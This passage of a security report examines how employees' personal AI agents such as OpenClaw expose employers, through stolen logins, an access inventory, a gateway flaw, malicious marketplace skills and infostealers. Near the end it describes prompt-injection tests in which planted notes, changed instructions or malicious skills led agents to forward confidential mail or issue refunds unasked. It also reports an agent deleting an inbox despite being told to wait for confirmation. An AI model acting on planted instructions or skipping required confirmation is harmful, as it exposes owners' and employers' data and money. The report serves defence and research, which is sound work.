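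Those twenty organisations are the closest available count of affected employers, but "potential victim" means only that a machine there probably communicated with the hackers' servers. Recorded Future did not establish what the hackers took. It worried most about firms that supply IT staff to other companies, since one infected contractor may have access to several clients.

In the few cases that Expel handled, the company laptops ran leading security products that watch for suspicious behaviour, but these products raised no alarm at first. They raised alerts later, after their makers had added the addresses of the hackers' servers. Hutchins thinks this is because the malware used the same programming languages as its victims, so it looked like ordinary work on a developer's machine. He notes that most personal computers have no such protection.

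Recorded Future advises companies to make contractors use managed devices, or a virtual desktop that runs on the company's servers, and to forbid developers to use their own devices. This would have addressed the 3CX pattern. It helps less when a candidate takes the test on a managed laptop, though the employer can then examine the machine and disconnect it. The same report recommends restricting developers to approved sources of outside code and giving staff a safe way to report a suspicious recruiter. Getting staff to report may be hard, since they would have to admit to looking for another job.

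Hacking someone's computer can also give the hackers a way into a company where the victim has never worked. North Korea places its own IT workers in foreign companies under false names, and Greig reports that some of them got jobs using identity documents taken from victims. The agencies found that the fake recruiters and the IT workers used the same internet addresses. A company can defend against this with its hiring checks, but not with controls on its existing employees' devices.

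### Two criminal cases

Criminals have also entered companies through employees' own computers. Some were later caught or boasted about it, which can make their cases easier to follow.

A criminal hacker breached Uber in September 2022. Uber said the hacker had probably bought a contractor's Uber password on a criminal market after malware infected the contractor's personal device. Each time the hacker tried to log in, the contractor received an approval request by phone, and after refusing several, the contractor accepted one. The hacker then got into other employees' accounts and internal tools and posted a message to the whole company on Slack. Uber blamed Lapsus$, a loose group known for extortion, and a London jury found in 2023 that a British teenager was responsible.

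The thefts from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other firms' data, were also the work of criminals. In 2024 a group that Mandiant tracked as financially motivated signed in to customers' accounts with stolen passwords and then demanded money. Mandiant and Snowflake notified roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. Infostealers had collected most of the passwords, some as early as 2020. The passwords were enough to sign in because nobody had changed them and the accounts did not require a second proof of identity. In several cases the malware had infected a computer that a contractor also used for games and pirated software.

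Neither group needed special skill at the first step, because someone else had already stolen the password. A state actor can buy passwords from the same sellers, and an employer could not tell from the login which kind of buyer was using it. It is hard to know how often attacks start with a login taken from a private device. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found stolen or misused identities behind 83% of the compromises it studied in the second half of 2025, but that figure does not separate out logins taken from private devices.

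### The cases side by side

The last column gives the control that would most probably have stopped each intrusion.

| Case | What was on the device | Time until the work system was entered | What the employer could see | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CX, 2022–23 (North Korea) | A work login with administrator rights, on a personal computer | Two days to the first known VPN login | A valid employee signing in | A VPN open only to managed computers |
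| fast-draft, March 2026 (North Korea, link probable) | Apparently the login for publishing the extension | At most nine days, if the 9 March infection supplied the login | No employer known; users saw an ordinary extension | A physical security key for each release |
| Contagious Interview tests taken on work laptops (North Korea) | The employee's work accounts and code | None, as the laptop was already a work system | Nothing at first, then late alerts | Running outside code only on an isolated machine |
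| Uber, 2022 (criminal) | A contractor's work password, on a personal device | Not published | Repeated login requests, then a valid login | A security key in place of approval by phone |
| Snowflake customers, 2024 (criminal) | Passwords to company data, some on contractors' computers | Up to about four years | Correct passwords, from unfamiliar places | A second proof of identity, or a changed password |

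## Listing what a personal agent can reach at work

The hackers got into 3CX with a work login they stole from an employee's own computer. An access inventory helps an employer find such logins before hackers do. For a personal agent, the inventory lists each thing the agent can open, where the credential for it is stored, what would cancel the access and what the employer's logs would show. The employee usually has to help, because much of this information is on a computer or in a subscription that the employer does not control.

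### What each part contributes

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) divides OpenClaw into the identities an agent can use, the actions it can take, and the things it keeps between runs. This shorter division suits an inventory better than the five parts described by Jin and colleagues or the seven in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026). An employer that checks only which apps its staff have connected learns about identities, but may miss the agent's access to a terminal or a folder of notes.

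The inventory starts with the agent's main program, which sets the minimum the agent can reach. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) found in *ASTELD* that OpenClaw's tools run with the full privileges of the account that started the program, typically the owner's everyday login. The agent can therefore read work documents the owner keeps on the computer, even if nobody has connected a work account. OpenClaw can confine risky commands to a container, a closed-off space with few privileges (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*), but this is optional, so the inventory should record whether the owner uses it.

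Through the terminal, the agent can run any program the owner can, including programs that connect to other machines. SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote computer's terminal, often relies on a key file in the owner's home folder, which the agent can use as easily as the owner can.

OpenClaw also operates its own copy of the Chrome browser, according to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The inventory should list the sites where the owner has signed in through that copy, since the owner may still be logged in to them. The same study describes companion apps that can give the agent access to a phone's camera, screen recording and location. A phone that shows work mail needs its own line in the inventory.

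Chat channels are easy to record badly because the agent may read a channel for information or take its owner's orders there. OpenClaw works with more than twenty chat services, including Slack, Microsoft Teams and WhatsApp. Li and colleagues point out that people designed these services for talking to each other, not for controlling a machine. For every channel that carries orders, the inventory should show who else can write there and whether the agent would accept an order from them. OpenClaw can keep a list of permitted senders and require a pairing code from strangers.

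A skill seldom appears in an employer's list of connected apps, but its programs run with whatever access the agent already has. The skill may also need a key to an outside service, which adds another secret. Scheduled tasks belong in the inventory too, because they show what the agent does without being asked.

### Where the secrets and notes are

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a test machine and compared copies of its disk taken before and after each action. They found nearly everything in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. It contained the settings, the logins for chat channels, the credentials for the language model providers, the agent's notes, and full transcripts of its sessions. Older copies of the settings file remained in the same folder.

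Most connections to work accounts depend on a refresh token. When a user approves a connection, the service issues an access token, which soon expires, and usually a refresh token, which the program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. The inventory should therefore show where refresh tokens are stored.

Li and colleagues found that the March 2026 version of OpenClaw stored its credentials in plain text, protected only by the computer's file permissions. OpenClaw's documentation describes an alternative, which is to keep a secret elsewhere, such as in a password manager, and put only a pointer to it in the settings. Users have to choose this option for each credential, and any plain-text copies remain until someone removes them. The option also excludes refresh tokens, so the connections most likely to matter to an employer need other protection, such as a separate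 computer or container.

Backups can hold the same secrets. Microsoft notes that backing up the whole OpenClaw folder also copies its tokens, while backing up only the workspace inside it does not. So the token for a work mailbox might also be on a backup drive at home.

The notes can describe the employer in some detail, though they are not permissions. One file holds what the agent has learned about its owner, which can include active projects. Another holds technical details and can list the machines the owner reaches by SSH. Transcripts contain more, because they record what each tool returned. When an agent summarises a work email, the email's text normally ends up in the transcript. Cancelling the mail connection does not remove that copy. Deleting the session does not remove it either, because OpenClaw only renames the file.

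*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes the readable memory files as an advantage because administrators can audit them without special tools. Administrators can do this only if they have access to the computer that stores the files.

### A work laptop, a home computer or a provider

How much of this the employer can see depends heavily on where the agent runs, and an agent on a work laptop is the easiest to find. The employer's security software can record that the program started, which skills it installed and which network connections it opened. Microsoft has published searches that can be run in its own products to find this activity, including under the older names Moltbot and Clawdbot. The employer can remove the software, isolate the laptop and cancel the agent's access to work accounts, but normally only the employee can disconnect private accounts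 such as WhatsApp or a personal mailbox.

The employer's rules on software, websites and copying files still apply to a work laptop. A VPN that admits only managed computers does not keep out an agent running on that laptop, because the laptop is managed.

If the agent runs on a home computer with work accounts connected, that computer normally doesn't have the employer's security software. The company can't inspect, isolate or wipe it without the owner's agreement. The employer does control its own end of each connection, so its administrators can look up and revoke the access that staff have approved. A VPN restricted to managed computers also keeps the home computer off the internal network.

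Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* warns that employers would find it extremely difficult to spot attackers using such an agent through connected work services. Kaspersky sells security monitoring, and the warning seems too strong for an agent with an official access grant, since Google's logs include the app's name. It is about right for an agent that works through a signed-in browser, because the employer sees only its employee connecting from the usual home IP address.

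Some people run OpenClaw on a rented server instead. The owner still has to maintain the software, but its connections to work accounts come from a data centre. An employer that checks where logins come from is more likely to notice these than another connection from the employee's home.

With a hosted agent such as Muse or a dot, the provider runs the program and holds the tokens. The employee's computer may hold only the login to the provider's service. The employer can see that staff have approved the provider's app and can revoke the approval. The employee can also disconnect the account, and the provider can suspend the agent. But the provider holds the record of what the agent read, and if the employee pays for the subscription privately, the employer probably has no contractual right to see it.

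An employer can wrongly assume that a managed-computer rule keeps out hosted agents. Microsoft evaluates its access policies when a user signs in, then issues the tokens. An employee who approves a hosted agent from a managed laptop may satisfy the rule, even though the tokens go to an agent in a data centre. Administrators should test whether their rules apply again when the tokens renew.

### Connected accounts and single sign-on

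Many institutions keep much of their working information in online services. A connector on a home computer sends its token directly to Google, Microsoft or Slack and gets mail or messages back, without using a work laptop or the VPN. The managed-computer rule that would probably have stopped the 3CX intrusion therefore doesn't block this access unless the employer applies a similar rule to the online services themselves. An employer that starts its inventory from a list of company laptops will miss agents that connect this way.

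How much an agent can reach through a connection depends on the type of connection. An OAuth grant has a scope, which is the set of things the user approved. In an example from Google's developer documentation, a token for Google Calendar does not give access to the user's contacts.

Single sign-on lets staff use one login for many services. Each token keeps its original scope, so the calendar token still opens only the calendar. But a browser session at the company's sign-on page may open mail, shared files, the payroll site and the maintenance system without another password. If an employee signs in there once with the agent's browser, the inventory should list every service the session can open, including those the employee never uses.

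According to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, each refresh token belongs to a combination of user and program, and the program can use it for any service it has permission to access. A single token may therefore cover mail, files and chat if the user approved all three. Microsoft's single sign-out ends browser sessions but leaves these tokens working.

### An engineer's inventory

Suppose an engineer at the planner's water company runs OpenClaw on a home computer. The company uses Google Workspace, Google's service for organisations, for mail and calendars, and Slack for chat. The engineer gave the agent access to the mailbox in March and, in a separate grant, to the calendar in May. The agent uses Slack with a token that lets it act as the engineer. It can also use the terminal on the home computer, where an SSH key gives access to a company server that stores flow meter readings. The engineer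 gives the agent orders through WhatsApp.

| Permission | What it opens | Where the secret is | Does changing the work password cancel it? | Do the company's logs distinguish agent from person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and send mail | The whole mailbox, including attachments and sign-in links from other services | A refresh token on the home computer | Yes | Yes, by app name, but only some Google plans log each action |
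| Calendar | Meetings, guests and joining links, plus any colleagues' calendars the engineer can see | A second refresh token on the home computer | No | Yes, as for mail |
| Slack | The channels and conversations the engineer can see | A token in the agent's settings | Assume not | Hardly, because the agent's messages appear as the engineer's |
| Terminal | The engineer's files on the home computer, and the flow-meter server | An SSH key in the home folder | No, the server accepts the key until someone removes it | No, the server records the engineer's key |
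| WhatsApp, for giving orders | The agent, and through it everything above | A login in the agent's folder | No, it is a private account | No, the company sees nothing |

The answers for mail and calendar differ because Google cancels an app's access to mail when the password changes, but a grant for the calendar alone continues to work. *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (Chun and Winser, 2016) announced the rule for apps with access to an organisation's Gmail, and Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* also describes it. After a security scare, the engineer might change the password, see the agent ask for the mailbox again and wrongly assume that everything had been disconnected.

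The rule has exceptions even for mail. It does not affect scripts built with Google's Apps Script or app passwords, which are separate passwords for programs that cannot use the normal login. If the company signs staff in to Google through another firm's single sign-on service, a password change there may not count as a change of the Google password. Revoking the agent's grants directly is more reliable than relying on a password change.

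At a company with Microsoft accounts, the answers would depend partly on how the engineer signed in. If the engineer used a password, changing it cancels the tokens of a program installed on the engineer's own computer. Tokens survive a password change if the engineer signed in with a fingerprint or a security key, or if the program runs on a server and has its own secret, as hosted agents probably do. Whether an administrator's password reset cancels such tokens depends on which Microsoft administration site the administrator uses. Microsoft's table shows that every kind of token ends when the user or an administrator explicitly revokes the refresh tokens.

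An agent might use Slack through a user token or a bot token. According to Slack's *Tokens*, a user token lets the agent see what the person sees, and anything the agent writes with it counts as the person's own action. A bot token belongs to the app, which has its own name and generally cannot read a private channel it has not joined. If an engineer set up the agent with a bot token, the inventory would list less Slack access, and colleagues could tell the agent's messages from the engineer's.

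Google's logs are more helpful, but limited. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* shows that a log entry gives the app, the action and the person on whose behalf the app acted. Google's *OAuth log events* also describes a field for whether an AI agent performed the action, but so far Google identifies the agent's product only for its own Workspace Studio. A value of "false" in an entry for OpenClaw would therefore be poor evidence that a person performed the action. The entry's usefulness also depends on the app's name, and someone who registers a private connector with Google can choose a vague one, such as "My assistant".

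Even a good log entry does not show whether the engineer asked for the action. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's transcripts often do, because an investigator can trace an action back to a message from the user, a scheduled task or the agent's own reasoning. Some actions still cannot be traced, partly because model providers may pass on only a summary of that reasoning. The transcripts are on the engineer's home computer, so the water company would have to ask for them. By then, OpenClaw may have deleted its separate activity logs, which it removes after 24 hours.

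To complete the terminal line, the engineer needs someone who runs the company's network to check whether the flow-meter server can connect to the systems that control pumps and valves. If it cannot, the inventory should record who checked and when. If it can, this key matters more than everything else in the table.

### Where inventories go wrong

Services do not always revoke access that people forget they granted. Google's refresh tokens stop working after six months without use, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026). Microsoft's usually last 90 days, but the program gets a new one each time it uses the old one. These limits eventually cut off an agent on a laptop that nobody uses anymore, but not one on a small home computer that still checks the mailbox every morning.

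Reinstalling an agent can leave its old token working. Google allows up to 100 refresh tokens for each combination of account and app, so the copy on an old computer may keep its access after the owner sets up the agent on a new one. The inventory should therefore count installations as well as apps. Asking employees once is not enough, because they may forget an installation or connect another account the next day. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* (2026) recommends a continuous inventory of unsanctioned agents. The company sells identity security products, but the advice is sensible even for an employer that only reviews its list of approved apps each month.

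An agent that a former employee set up with a bot token could go on reading a Slack channel that everyone assumes is private to the team. Slack's *Manage deactivated members apps and integrations* explains that when an organisation deactivates a member's account, the permissions specific to that member end. But a bot token does not depend on the person, and Slack recommends this type partly because the app can stay installed after the person leaves. Ordinary Slack tokens are also long-lived unless the app's developer exchanges them for ones that expire, as Slack's *Using token rotation* describes.

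Contractors add another gap. When someone from another organisation uses a Microsoft account to work as a guest, the host organisation cannot revoke that person's refresh tokens, so the person's own employer has to do it. A water company that uses outside maintenance firms should find out whom to call at each one before an incident happens.

Shared chat channels make the inventory incomplete in a way that the engineer cannot fix. An agent that can read a channel can read what every colleague writes there, including people who have never installed an agent. An outside contractor in the same channel may also have a personal agent, with a token that the water company did not issue and may not be able to see. The company could list all its own employees' agents correctly and still have others reading its messages. The only practical remedy at the inventory stage is to go through the channels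 as well as the people, starting with channels that include outsiders, and ask members which agents they have connected.

One agent may also take part in several channels. Jin and colleagues warn that sensitive information in OpenClaw's stored state can outlast a single conversation and affect later behaviour, including in other channels or with other users. The agent's notes could therefore contain a fact about a pumping station from a closed channel when someone asks it a question in another. A list of permissions by channel would make the two channels look separate.

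People most often leave out the agent's notes, because notes don't look like access. After the engineer disconnects everything in the table, the agent's files may still contain the name of the flow-meter server, the engineer's nickname for it, current projects and the text of old work emails. The folder may also hold photographs or documents that the engineer sent to the agent over WhatsApp, which the company's systems never handled. None of this gives access to anything by itself, but anyone who read it would learn which systems exist and who looks after them.

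An employer has good reason to ask about these notes but less reason to read them, since the same folder probably contains the engineer's private conversations. As a compromise, the employer can give the engineer a list of system names, sites and projects to search for, and record what turns up. The search has to include any backups of the folder and old transcripts, which OpenClaw keeps after the user deletes a session.

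## Checking how people have lost control of their agents

The water company's inventory lists what an intruder could reach through the engineer's agent, but not how the intruder would get control of it. Since OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026, security companies have documented faults in the program, skills that install malware, and infostealers that copy agents' files. Researchers have also measured, mostly in tests, how often agents obey planted instructions. Employers appear in these reports mainly as possible victims. The clearest losses to organisations so far are large bills for AI use that they never authorised.

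An agent can also go wrong when nobody attacks it. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, wrote that an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails from Yue's main inbox despite being told to wait for confirmation. According to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*, Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

### A link that gave away the agent

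The owner of an OpenClaw agent can manage it through a control page in the browser. The page holds a token that lets the owner give the agent's gateway orders. Until the end of January 2026, a specially made link could make the page send this token to an attacker's server. The attacker could then change the agent's settings, including those that restrict its commands, and run programs on the owner's computer.

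Kasabji's *The OpenClaw security crisis* credits Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst with finding the flaw. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-25253, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. According to the advisory in GitLab's database, keeping the agent off the public internet didn't protect the owner, because the owner's browser made the connection. The engineer's agent, on a home computer behind a router, would have been as vulnerable as one on a rented server.

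OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29. SonicWall found that this initial fix made the page ask for confirmation before connecting to a new address. That stops an attack that needs only one click, but an owner who approves the request can still lose the token. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* to staff and students dates the first public disclosure to 3 February, so the update was available slightly before most people heard of the problem. Many did not install it; according to Techzine, most of the copies that the security company SecurityScorecard found online in February were older versions.

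It is unclear how many owners, if any, lost a token this way. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows that the flaw is not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It also puts the chance that anyone will exploit the flaw below 1%, an estimate that normally covers the next thirty days. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody monitors most home computers and a stolen token leaves little for the owner to notice.

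Some owners made attacks easier by leaving the gateway open to the internet. Kasabji reports that automated scans for OpenClaw began within hours of its appearance on a popular programmers' forum on 26 January. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln showed that some open copies exposed AI service keys, Slack credentials and complete chat histories. O'Reilly was a researcher, and Kasabji does not report whose Slack workspaces these were, but the finding is good evidence that an open agent can expose an employer's conversations.

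Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, leaked far more tokens. Its badly protected database exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million agent tokens. Kasabji warns that this could affect employers whose staff had connected Moltbook using work credentials, but does not name any employer that was harmed.

### Why the counts of exposed agents differ

Reported counts of OpenClaw copies reachable from the internet range from about 21,600 to more than 312,000, and one is higher still. Security companies call each running copy an instance. Some of the main counts are below.

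| Instances | Who counted | Date | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | Censys | 31 January 2026 | Control pages under two of OpenClaw's older names |
| 31,674 | Bitsight | 8 February 2026 | Instances seen, up from 679 on 27 January |
| 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | February 2026 | Instances on 28,663 internet addresses |
| 42,665 | Maor Dayan | Early 2026 | Instances found, of which Dayan verified 5,194 as vulnerable |
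| 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Peak in February 2026 | Instances recognised by how they respond |
| 63,070 | Censys | 31 March 2026 | Instances that responded around that day |
| 605,904 | A public watchboard | Undated | Instances on its list |

The number of instances was growing so fast that it changed a lot within a few days. SecurityScorecard's total rose from 24,034 to more than 40,000 before the company finished its report.

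The search method affects the count even more. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, explains that some tools count only programs that announce their name, while others recognise OpenClaw from several features of its response. Counts made on the same day by the two methods can differ by a factor of 1,000. Even a careful search can use the wrong terms. The January search in Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* looked for the names Moltbot and Clawdbot in page titles, so it would have missed pages that already used the name OpenClaw.

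A total may also include machines that are no longer online. fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* gives a total of 605,904, almost ten times what Censys found on 31 March. If the list keeps old entries, it will grow even when owners are taking their agents offline. The 312,000 could also include old entries, though a broader search would raise the total too.

Some figures have changed meaning as people repeated them. Wang and colleagues say 220,000 copies of OpenClaw are in use, but the title of the article they cite is about copies exposed to the internet. The total in use must be larger, because many owners never expose theirs.

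CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, as owners updated the program and closed off access. This is plausible but uncertain, because it compares a February figure from SecurityScorecard with a March figure from Censys. Censys' own count rose from 21,639 to 63,070 over a similar period, although it changed its search in between.

Censys found that most exposed instances still required a token, so not just anyone could use them. Dayan verified about 12% of the instances as vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard classed 63% as vulnerable. The difference may be because testing instances directly usually gives a lower figure than inferring vulnerability from old version numbers.

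SecurityScorecard also linked 549 of the instances to earlier breach activity, but hackers did not necessarily get in through OpenClaw. The breach may be older than the agent, or a rented server may have an address that someone else used before. Kasabji reports that 98.6% of the exposed instances in one study ran on cloud or hosting services, so almost none were on home computers. These counts therefore matter to the water company mainly if someone on its staff rents a server for an agent, and they are of very little use for judging an agent like the engineer's.

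Blocking access from the internet is the right remedy for an exposed instance, but it only limits who can contact the agent, which keeps its connections to mail and chat. CyberDesserts points out that an employer that scans only its own internet addresses can miss an employee's rented server. The employer can then wrongly conclude that it has no exposed agents.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the marketplace where OpenClaw's users find skills. In early February 2026 the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills there and judged 341 malicious. Koi (2026) traced 335 of those to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

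Most of the skills were presented as popular tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers or video summarisers. Their instructions included first installing another program, which was malware. On Macs it was usually Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Seventeen were supposed to connect an agent to Google's mail, calendar and documents. These are the most worrying for an employer, because the people looking for them may have work accounts to connect.

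The marketplace made this easy because anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, and nobody reviewed the code. Kasabji mentions no automatic checks either. A check for instructions telling users to download a program from an unrelated site would probably have caught most of the ClawHavoc skills, since they used nearly identical wording.

Most of these skills used the agent only as bait, and users who followed the instructions installed ordinary malware. Trend Micro found that the Mac infostealer did not take a common type of file in which people store keys to AI services. Of the original 341 skills, Koi describes only one, a supposed weather tool, whose sole purpose was to copy the agent's own stored secrets. Two others worked as advertised but also gave an attacker control of the computer.

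By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, more than double its earlier total. ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Kasabji puts the share at roughly 20%, which does not fit Koi's numbers. He also cites the security company Bitdefender, which found about 900 malicious packages and gave the same rough share. That would imply a marketplace of only about 4,500 skills, so Bitdefender was probably working from an earlier or partial copy.

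Koi counted skills rather than the people who installed them, and some skills may have had no users. According to Kasabji, one account uploaded 354 malicious packages. None of these reports identifies an employer that lost data through ClawHavoc. Bitdefender found OpenClaw on company computers, so an infected skill could have ended up on one. The consequences would have been like those of any infostealer on a work laptop.

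ClawHub removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns and began checking new ones. It uses VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and its own scanner, ClawScan. In June it added a tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reviewed how well the checks worked from February to May and found five malicious skills that they had not blocked. Two installed infostealers by the same method as ClawHavoc. Another contained a file so large that scanners would not process it. The software company JFrog had publicly reported that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's security software, so both teams have a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone could check whether these skills were available.

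The other two of the five used the agent itself. One gave financial advice and directed the agent to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The agent fetched the list of products from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the advice after installation. A check at upload cannot determine whether such a skill is safe. Unit 42 recommends watching which outside servers a skill contacts and comparing them with the skill's documentation.

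Attackers can also tamper with an honest maker's software. In September 2026 someone compromised a memory plug-in for OpenClaw made by the company MemTensor. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) summarises a report that the attackers got into the system MemTensor used to release its software. Three releases of the plug-in then contained malware, which ran when the agent started or looked something up in its memory. It copied keys for cloud services and code repositories, which often belong to an employer. As with 3CX, checking the publisher's name would not have helped. Waiting a few days before installing new versions might have helped if someone noticed the problem in that time, and so might keeping the agent on a version someone had examined.

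### Stolen agent files

In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, described a case in which malware copied the files of a victim's OpenClaw agent. The files included the agent's settings with its gateway token, private keys that identified the owner's device, and notes about the owner and the agent's behaviour. As with the engineer's folder, these notes may have described the owner's work.

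Hudson Rock concluded that the infostealer had no special function for OpenClaw and had taken the files during a general sweep for secrets. But Hudson Rock also says the sweep looked for certain folder names, and gives OpenClaw's as an example. If the malware's list did include that name, whoever wrote the list would have known that the folder was worth taking, and the theft was less accidental than Hudson Rock suggests.

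Hudson Rock used its own AI system to assess the files, and the assessment described how an attacker could combine them to take over the victim's whole digital identity. The company did not report that anyone had done this. The stolen gateway token allows a remote connection only if the attacker can reach the victim's gateway over the internet. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) classifies the theft as a realised harm, but it is a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database, so it does not independently confirm the case.

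Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would build functions specifically for agents' files. This happened within months for coding agents, which write and run software for developers. *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* describes several infostealers whose instructions name the files of Claude, Cursor, Codex and similar tools. Its author, Rubín, leads a research team at Gen, the company behind Norton antivirus. Over three months, Gen detected two of these infostealers on the computers of tens of thousands of its customers, though its software may have blocked many of the infections. Rubín does not name OpenClaw among the targeted agents.

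Infostealers can change their targets quickly because many of them fetch their list of target files from the criminals' server. When an agent becomes popular, the criminals can add its folder to the list without rewriting the malware.

A more recent case is Aoki, an infostealer that researchers first saw in 2026. Its earlier versions took browser data, wallets and password managers. Coker (2026) reports in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* that by October it was also copying login files from Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The security company Symantec does not know who runs Aoki, but thinks its other targets suggest that the thieves want money.

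Thieves can make money from a stolen AI account without looking at its owner's employer. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic warned some users that criminals had copied their Claude login sessions and were using up their paid allowance. It signed the affected sessions out, removed the saved payment cards and refunded charges it identified as unauthorised, according to *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026). Anthropic had no reason to think the malware came through Claude.

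Okta, which sells login systems to companies, cites a bill of nearly $1 million at one organisation and a loss of $600,000 in AI credits at another after a key was stolen. It doesn't report that either case began with a personal agent. A spending limit on each account would have reduced both losses.

Okta also studied data stolen from 5,871 infected computers, which criminals released for free on 2 August 2026. It found login tokens for Anthropic's services on 404 of the computers (about 7%) and for Google on 4,144 (about 71%). Most of the Google tokens had not yet expired, compared with fewer than a third of Anthropic's. Okta concluded that most of the computers held AI-related tokens, but only by counting the Google logins, which also open ordinary mail. A thief who wants someone's mailbox is still more likely to find a way in through the browser. Agent files add details such as the names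 of work systems and SSH details, and sometimes a refresh token for an account the owner is not signed in to.

The closest thing to a case of harm to an employer is an advertisement on a criminal forum for access to the computer of a chief executive who used OpenClaw. According to Claw Times, which summarised reporting by VentureBeat, the buyer would get all the executive's conversations with the agent and the company's full production database, the live data its services run on. Sellers on these forums sometimes exaggerate or invent what they have. Even if this seller was honest, they already controlled the computer and may not have reached the database through the agent. The agent's notes would have made the access more valuable by explaining what was there.

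When thieves have copied an agent's files, someone has to use a clean computer to cancel the agent's sessions, keys and grants, including those for every connected service. Okta hopes that a newer browser technique, which ties a login session to one device, will eventually make copied sessions useless on other devices. Chrome on Windows has supported it since March 2026, but each website must also adopt it.

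### Tests of prompt injection on a live OpenClaw

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when an outsider plants false information in an agent. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with a real Gmail account, a local folder of files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. The twelve scenarios ended in some kind of harm. In one, the agent forwarded confidential work emails to an outside address, and in another it sent an email giving a stranger control of the owner's cloud account.

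The researchers first asked the agent directly for each harmful action, without any tampering. They then asked again after planting false notes, changing the agent's instructions or its profile of the owner, or installing a malicious skill. They planted the material in one session and asked for the action in another, except for some of the false notes, which stayed within one conversation. A false note might record that the owner routinely issued refunds in bulk. The agent had stopped to confirm such refunds before it read the note, but afterward it went ahead.

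| Tampering | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| False notes | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Changed instructions or profile | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| Malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% |

Each figure is the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the harmful action without asking first. The researchers checked the outcome independently of the agent, for instance by seeing whether the email had arrived. They repeated every case five times, so each rate without tampering comes from sixty attempts, and Opus 4.6's 10% represents six of those.

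Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 3.3% of attempts when a malicious skill contained only written instructions, but in 100% when the skill contained a small program, because the agent ran the program without reading it. A model that is better at recognising bad instructions therefore gives an employer little protection against a bad program. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the program and refused, so its rate was 77.1%.

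The researchers then tested defences, using Sonnet 4.5. The most effective was a security skill that made the agent work through a checklist before acting. It cut the attacks' success rate from 26.7% to 1.7% without tampering, from 89.2% to 17.5% with false notes, and from 85.4% to 9.2% with changed instructions. With malicious skills the rate fell less, from 88.5% to 63.8%. The checklist had to be loaded at the start of each session, because installing it and leaving the agent to use it had little effect.

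Another defence told the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its notes and instructions. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%. But the agents accepted at most 13.2% of the owner's legitimate changes. An agent that can hardly learn its owner's preferences would annoy most people, and they would probably turn the protection off.

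These experiments start with the attacker already in a strong position. The planted text arrived as a chat message that the agent treated as coming from its owner, or in a skill that someone had installed. Prompt injection more usually means text from a stranger, such as an email that the agent reads while summarising the inbox. The rates therefore don't reflect how likely an attacker is to get the stronger access assumed here. The researchers themselves also made the request that set off the harmful action, so the rates don't reflect how likely an owner is to make such a request later.

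The method may understate the danger in another respect, because the researchers counted an attack as a failure if the agent asked for confirmation. A real owner might press "yes", as the Uber contractor eventually did. But no outside system limited where the agent could send mail, so an employer with such limits could expect less harm from the same mistake.

### What a success rate means over many attempts

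AI developers publish how often injected instructions work against their models in system cards, which describe the tests run on a model at release. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 reports that no injected instructions worked in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen with its longer reasoning mode on, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. With 200 attempts, an attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Because the rates vary so much by setting, a single figure for Opus 4.6 would mislead anyone deciding whether to let it read work email.

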